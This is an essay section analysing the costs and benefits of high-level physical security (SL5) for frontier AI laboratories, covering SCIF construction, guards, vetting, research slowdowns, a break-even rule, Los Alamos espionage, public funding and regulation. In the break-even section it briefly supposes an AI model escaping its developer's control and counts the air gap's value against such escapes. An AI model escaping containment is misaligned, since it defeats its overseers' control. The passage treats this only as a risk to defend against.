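Guards, air gaps and observers all cost money, and some also slow research. The slowdown can cost far more than the building, but it is easy to overlook because no one bills the laboratory for it. A laboratory should estimate each cost separately before comparing the total with what a theft would cost.

### Building the room

Published prices for SCIFs are fairly consistent. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), a guide from the advisory firm Plante Moran, puts the cost at about $500 per square foot for a large SCIF and often more than $1,000 for a small or complex one. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000. These are rough trade averages, and special cases can cost far more. The White House Situation Room renovation cost about $9,100 per square foot, based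 on the $50 million price and 5,500 square feet reported in Long's *Inside the White House Situation Room, fresh off a $50 million facelift* (2023).

An old military costing tool shows where the money goes. USACE's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), from the US Army Corps of Engineers, starts with the price of an ordinary office and adds a factor for each secure feature:

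cost per square foot = office price × (1 + construction factors + security factors)

In the guidance's example, the office price is $252. A 7,500-square-foot SCIF without radio shielding adds 0.8 times that price for construction and 0.9 times for security during the building work, for a total of about $681. With shielding and the highest risk rating, the total would be about $984. The guidance expired in 2014 and its prices are out of date, but the proportions are still informative. In the unshielded example, securing the building work costs more than the extra construction.

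If the hypothetical laboratory allows 150 square feet per person and pays $1,000 per square foot, a building for its 100 model staff would cost $15 million, and one for all 500 research staff would cost $75 million. Spread over ten years, the annual cost would be $1.5 million or $7.5 million.

None of these prices includes a secure data centre. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Much of that would presumably pay for processors and power that a company needs anyway, so only the extra cost of security belongs in the comparison. That extra cost could still be large. For example, if security added 5 percent to the cost of a $20 billion data centre, it would cost $1 billion, or $100 million a year over ten years.

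The building's layout also affects working time. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that the 2025 SCIF rules are pushing bathrooms and kitchens out of the secure area. If each of the invented laboratory's 100 model staff leaves and returns four times a day, they make 800 trips through the mantrap. At 30 seconds each, those trips would occupy it for 6 hours and 40 minutes a day. A second mantrap would probably pay for itself quickly.

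### Guards and background checks

A guard post staffed at all hours needs 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time guards once holidays and illness are included. If a hypothetical laboratory has ten such posts and each guard costs $150,000 a year, guarding costs $7.5 million a year.

The US government's prices give a rough idea of what thorough vetting costs, although a private company can't simply buy the same service. According to *What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, an article on a job board for people with security clearances, a Top Secret investigation cost $5,890 in fiscal year 2026. The article forecast another rise in 2027, but the Pentagon agency that carries out the investigations announced that it planned to keep its 2026 rates (DCSA, 2025). At that price, checking all 500 research staff every 13 months would cost about $2.7 million a year.

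Waiting for a clearance can cost much more than the background check itself. Jones, in *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, cites a government report that the average time for a Top Secret investigation fell from 163 days to 57 within three quarters. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances had lengthened between 2022 and 2025, so the improvement is recent and may not last. If a researcher costs $2 million a year and can do nothing useful while she waits, a 57-day wait costs about $312,000 and a 163-day wait about $893,000. Giving new staff useful work on older models while they wait therefore saves more than negotiating a cheaper background check.

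### Slower research and idle computers

Some AI safety researchers argue that physical security slows work much less than going without the internet or having a second person inspect every program that touches the weights. Waiting for an approval can take a morning, while swiping a badge takes seconds.

The invented laboratory has 40 people who submit programs to the Weight Enclave and six who can sign them. If each submission takes 15 minutes to review, six signers working eight hours a day can review 192 programs a day. But if each researcher submits six a day, 240 arrive. After 20 working days the backlog is 960 programs, and a new one waits a week. Two more signers would clear that queue for about $4 million a year. A laboratory can therefore recover some of the lost speed by spending money, and should do so before it accepts a large slowdown for the sake of security.

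Expensive processors may also sit idle while their users wait. If the invented laboratory spends $1 billion a year on computing and delays leave 5 percent of it unused, it wastes $50 million a year. Running less sensitive jobs that already have approval during the idle time would recover part of that.

A slowdown can also postpone income. At 80 percent of normal speed, a ten-month project takes twelve and a half months. If the finished model would earn $100 million a month in profit, the delay costs $250 million, which is more than the value of the researchers' time lost in a year of the slowdown.

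### Staff who leave or never join

The best evidence on resignations comes from a trial at the Chinese travel company Trip.com. Bloom, Han and Liang (2024), in *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance*, studied 1,612 engineering, marketing and finance staff for six months. People with odd-numbered birthdays could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the others came in all five days. In the office group, 7.2 percent resigned, compared with 4.8 percent in the hybrid group.

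At the invented laboratory, a difference of 2.4 percentage points every six months would mean about 24 extra resignations a year among 500 staff, or five among 100. If replacing each person costs $1 million, 24 resignations would add $24 million a year. But the trial's margin of error is wide, and for 500 staff it runs from less than one extra resignation a year to 47.

The effect also varied between groups of staff. Among women, 9.2 percent of the office group resigned, compared with 4.2 percent of the hybrid group, while the differences for men and for managers were too small to distinguish from chance. A laboratory that ends home working could therefore lose more women than men, and an average for the whole staff would not show this.

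AI researchers may react differently from employees of a travel company. They have more offers from rivals, and a Red Zone is harder to put up with than an ordinary office. But some may accept the restrictions because they believe the work is important. The trial measured the effect of offering flexibility, and taking it away might cause more resentment.

Bloom and colleagues found that hybrid work had no effect on performance reviews over two years or on the amount of code that engineers wrote. This suggests that if researchers in a secure laboratory get less done, the lack of internet access and the need for approvals are likelier causes than having to come to the office.

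Recruitment could suffer most if the facility is far from a city. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, as saying that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The article adds that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, by a measure based on undergraduate degrees, and that many of them might be impossible to vet fully. A company can't count the people its security rules deter from applying, so it should ask those who turn down its offers whether the rules influenced them.

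### Less scrutiny from outside

Measures that keep spies out also hinder academics, journalists and regulators. Employees under strict confidentiality agreements may hesitate to report a danger, and a company can use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing test result. Nobody has a convincing estimate of how much harm this does. A laboratory can reduce the harm by giving staff a protected way to contact a regulator and by letting outside evaluators publish their conclusions once someone has checked them for secrets.

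### The break-even rule

Let p₀ be the yearly probability of theft without the measures and p₁ the probability with them. Let L be the loss from a theft and C the yearly cost of the measures. The laboratory should adopt them if:

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Dividing by the fall in probability gives the smallest loss that justifies the cost:

L > C / (p₀ − p₁)

Suppose each of the invented laboratory's 500 research staff costs $2 million a year, and the measures slow all of them by 20 percent. The slowdown costs $200 million a year. The building, guards and vetting come to $17.7 million on the assumptions above, and alarms, inspections and repairs bring the facility to $20 million. If the measures cut the yearly probability of theft by 10 percentage points, the break-even loss is:

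$220 million / 0.10 = $2.2 billion

If the measures affect only the 100 model staff, the slowdown costs $40 million. Adding the same $20 million for the facility gives a break-even loss of $0.6 billion. A smaller building would lower the break-even loss slightly.

The smaller programme may also prevent fewer thefts, since the other 400 people would still work with some of the methods on ordinary computers. If it cuts the probability of theft by only 5 percentage points, the break-even loss doubles to $1.2 billion.

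A laboratory choosing between the two programmes should compare the larger one's extra benefit with its extra cost. Suppose the version for 100 people cuts the annual probability of theft by 7 percentage points and the version for 500 cuts it by 10. The extra 3 points cost another $160 million a year, so they are worth buying only if a theft would cost more than $5.3 billion. If a theft would cost $3 billion, both programmes pass the simple test, but the smaller one leaves the laboratory $70 million a year better off than the larger one.

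### The inputs that decide the result

The break-even loss depends far more on the slowdown and the fall in probability than on the cost of the facility. For 500 staff, doubling that cost to $40 million raises the break-even loss only from $2.2 billion to $2.4 billion. The next table keeps the cost at $20 million and varies the other two inputs.

| Slowdown for 500 staff | Yearly cost | Break-even loss if the probability falls by 2 points | By 10 points | By 20 points |
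|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $70 million | $3.5 billion | $0.7 billion | $0.35 billion |
| 10% | $120 million | $6 billion | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion |
| 20% | $220 million | $11 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 40% | $420 million | $21 billion | $4.2 billion | $2.1 billion |

These figures exclude idle computing, which would add $50 million, and resignations, which would add $24 million. Including both raises the yearly cost with a 20 percent slowdown to $294 million and the break-even loss to about $2.9 billion.

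The slowdown is the easiest of the uncertain inputs to measure. The laboratory could have one team work offline for two months while a similar team works normally, then compare how many experiments each completes. The fall in the probability of theft is much harder to estimate because thefts are rare and some go unnoticed, though hired attackers can at least show which routes are still open.

The number of people SL5 would affect is also disputed. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on weights, told AI Frontiers that it would burden only small groups, because most work at a laboratory doesn't require reading the weights of the full model. But under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, everyone who uses the isolated network has to work in a Red Zone. If Nevo is right, SL5 would affect about 50 people in the invented laboratory, and the break-even loss would be $0.4 billion. If the draft's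 rule covered 300 people, the break-even loss would be $1.4 billion.

The loss from stolen weights is the business that goes to a rival, plus any damage the thief does. The cost of training is a poor estimate of this loss, because the company still has its model. The loss shrinks as newer models replace the stolen one.

The rule as stated covers only theft, but an air gap also makes it harder for a model to escape. If the measures also cut the yearly probability of a $5 billion escape by 2 points, that benefit is worth $100 million a year, and the break-even loss from theft falls from $2.2 billion to $1.2 billion. After the incidents of 2026, a laboratory would be wrong to leave this benefit out.

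### Harms that money does not capture

If a thief used a stolen model to help make a biological weapon, most of the victims would have no connection to the company. Comparing costs and benefits stops being useful when the estimated loss is this large. For a loss of $1 trillion, a $220 million programme breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by about one in 4,500. Nobody can estimate the probability of theft that precisely. At this scale, it makes more sense to decide what level of protection a dangerous model needs, then look for the cheapest way to provide it.

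The measures can also do harm that the rule doesn't count. Staff have to report foreign friends and accept monitoring of their work. Researchers from some countries may lose opportunities even though they have done nothing wrong. If only a few companies can afford SL5, strict security could concentrate control over powerful AI. These harms don't necessarily outweigh the benefits, but adding a few million dollars to the yearly cost would not account for them.

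### Is offline work bearable?

An air gap plausibly costs far more than guards and locks, but it can be about as good value. Suppose guards and locks account for $20 million of the invented laboratory's yearly cost and 1 point of the fall in probability, while offline work and code review account for $200 million and 9 points. The first group breaks even at a loss of $2 billion and the second at about $2.2 billion, although in practice the air gap also depends on the locks.

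A developer who worked on an air-gapped military network in Israel for about six years says that working this way is annoying but workable, especially if a company starts early. A company that begins now can let people work from home while it tries out a second secure office closer to where they live. If it waits until the danger is urgent, it will probably ban home working. This is one person's experience, and much of it predates today's AI tools.

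Critics reply that working offline becomes a greater disadvantage as online AI tools improve. A frontier laboratory can run its own models on an air-gapped network, so it would keep the most important tool. But its engineers may rely on a dozen products from other companies, and each supplier would have to agree to a separate installation, which the laboratory would have to maintain. The loss is probably smaller for a frontier laboratory than for an ordinary software company, but it won't be zero.

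*Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a post for chief information security officers, suggests ways to find out early how security measures would affect work. With employees' consent, the company could record which websites they use for work and look for a replacement for each, such as a downloaded copy of Wikipedia. Engineers could also test a secure way of accessing the weights, report problems and go back to the old way while someone fixes them, which they couldn't do once the danger was urgent.

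### Can any defence stop a state?

Some security specialists argue that no measures would reliably protect a file in daily use against a state's highest-priority operation. They add that companies will refuse the strictest requirements, adopt something weaker and describe it as equivalent. The second point is more worrying for anyone judging a facility, because a label such as "SL5" could hide many exceptions.

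However, the case for SL5 doesn't depend on perfect protection. One definition of success is that a top-priority operation would fail 80 to 90 percent of the time over two years, which is a theft probability of about 5 to 11 percent a year. If the probability without the measures is 20 percent a year, the measures would cut it by 9 to 15 percentage points. If the sceptics are right and it only falls to 18 percent, the hypothetical laboratory's break-even loss is $11 billion. The two sides mainly disagree about how much the measures would reduce the probability of theft, which nobody has measured.

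Most attackers are also weaker than the one SL5 is meant to stop. Foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from American industry thousands of times a year, according to GAO, and few of those attempts can be billion-dollar operations. But government rules and inspections don't guarantee that every company closes its security gaps. ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA listed 1,032 open vulnerabilities in contractors' security programmes in September 2025.

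### Would secrecy reduce transparency or encourage racing?

If companies treat their methods as secrets, they may also publish less about safety. Defenders of secrecy answer that a company can protect its training methods while disclosing test results, incidents and the limits of its safeguards. That is possible in principle, but the company decides what counts as a method and will be tempted to define the term broadly. The answer is convincing only if the company commits in advance to a list of what it will publish and an outsider can check what it withholds.

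*Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more unusual objection that each improvement in security would make racing to build AI a little more attractive. If anyone could steal any model, there would be little profit in training one, so companies would invest less. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a very capable system could dominate the others, so everyone would have a reason to race.

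The post itself points out a problem with this argument, which assumes that states could already steal models from the leading companies. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in a single funding round, so investors either don't expect theft or believe they will profit anyway. The post also leaves out misuse, and accepts that people who worry mainly about misuse have a much stronger case for security.

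Theft can speed up a race too, because it gives a lagging rival a capable model without the cost of developing it. A company that could suddenly lose its lead also has little reason to slow down for safety tests. The racing argument is a reason to combine security with limits on development, but a weak reason to leave models vulnerable to theft.

### What happened at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the secret New Mexico town where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, was a real test of isolation. AI Frontiers describes how the authorities fenced the town, separated working groups and had scientists live on site with their families. Background checks covered the whole Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak.

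Isolation did not prevent fast research at Los Alamos. The laboratory opened in spring 1943, and its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945. But a modern company can't count on the conditions the laboratory had: almost unlimited government money, and scientists who were motivated by a world war and couldn't easily take a better-paid job at a competitor.

Isolation also failed to stop espionage at Los Alamos. At least four people there spied for the Soviet Union: the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the machinist David Greenglass and the technician Oscar Seborer. Nobody caught any of them during the war. According to AI Frontiers, staff could not communicate with the outside world, but Fuchs drove to Santa Fe in June 1945 and handed a courier a description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed that design. Historians often estimate that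 spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

Los Alamos compartmentalized information less strictly than the rest of the Manhattan Project. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held regular colloquia at which scientists from different groups discussed their problems, although the project's military head, Leslie Groves, disliked them. Open discussion helped the research but also let spies learn about work outside their own groups. Stricter rules would have limited what the spies Hall and Greenglass could learn, but Fuchs, who was also a spy, worked on the plutonium bomb and needed to know how it worked.

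The Fuchs case is much stronger evidence about methods than about weights, because Fuchs could write the main features of a bomb on a few sheets of paper. A laboratory that isolates its staff to protect its methods should therefore assume that this only modestly reduces the chance that a state will steal them. The benefit may be a delay of a year or two, and whether that justifies isolating staff depends on what the company or its government would do with the time.

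### Acting now or preparing to switch

The SL5 Task Force's six-month target for activating SL5 would let a company postpone most of these costs. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives the period as three to six months and warns that, without a special effort, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory could keep a building ready and rehearse the change for $30 million a year. Running the full programme for 500 people costs $190 million more. If the programme lowers the probability of theft by 10 percentage points, running it now is better than preparing if a theft would cost more than $1.9 billion today. Below that, preparing and waiting is better.

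Doing nothing is harder to defend. Suppose the laboratory may have a model in three years whose theft would cost $20 billion. Preparation could cut the time needed to switch to the full programme from two years to six months. Over the 18 months saved, the full programme would reduce expected losses by $3 billion, or about $2.7 billion after running costs. Three years of preparation cost $90 million, so preparing pays if the chance of ever having such a model is above roughly 3.4 percent.

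Some preparations cost very little. *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* gives the example of laying extra network cables in a building and leaving them unused. Buildings and specialised hardware cost far more, and a company has to start on them years ahead.

The plan to tighten security later has two weaknesses. A spy who joins during the relaxed years will still be there when security tightens, and a device hidden in the building may be too. The laboratory should therefore begin strict vetting and hardware inspection well before the other measures. Managers may also keep postponing the switch because it will always delay some deadline. They should write down in advance which test result triggers it, and give someone outside the product team the authority to start it.

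### When the public should pay

A company bears only part of the loss from a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the company $1 billion and the rest of society $5 billion, and a security programme would cut the annual probability of theft by 10 percentage points. The company should spend no more than $100 million a year on the programme, while society as a whole would gain from spending up to $600 million. If the programme cost $220 million a year, it would be worthwhile for society, but the company would not pay for it alone. A public contribution of $120 million a year would cover the difference.

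IFP makes this argument for the United States and adds that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't. Its proposal starts with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train large ones. The pilots would let the government test equipment, train staff and protect a model found to be dangerous after it was trained. Full-scale facilities would come later, owned by the government and operated by public-private partnerships, like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

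The proposal also includes help that a company can't easily buy, such as better vetting and quarterly attacks by the intelligence agencies to test its defences. This may be a better use of public money than paying for walls, which a wealthy company can afford itself.

Public ownership has drawbacks. The government would gain influence over a private company's most valuable product, and a facility housing several companies would be a tempting target. Taxpayers might also pay for security the companies would have bought themselves. Starting with pilots limits these risks because the government can end them if they don't work.

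### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice. Signatories set a security goal that specifies which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders. The code's measures for unreleased weights include encryption, a register of every place that stores them, and background checks on people who could gain access. Other measures limit who may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and include regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices. Companies may use different measures if they achieve the same aims.

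A signatory to the code therefore needs substantial physical security, but not a SCIF, an air gap or a rule that all research happen on site. A well-run facility at RAND's SL3 would probably meet many of its requirements.

American requirements are looser. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers, but lets them choose the level of protection. The security partnerships in the June 2026 memorandum are voluntary, and the safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September would not require a particular kind of building.

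These rules barely change the break-even calculation. SB-53's maximum fine of $1 million is less than half a percent of the $220 million that the larger programme would cost the hypothetical laboratory each year. A rule that set the same minimum security standard for every developer would matter more, because a company would no longer fall behind its competitors by following it. However, regulators would have to inspect the buildings and test the controls, or a company could gain an advantage by complying only on paper.
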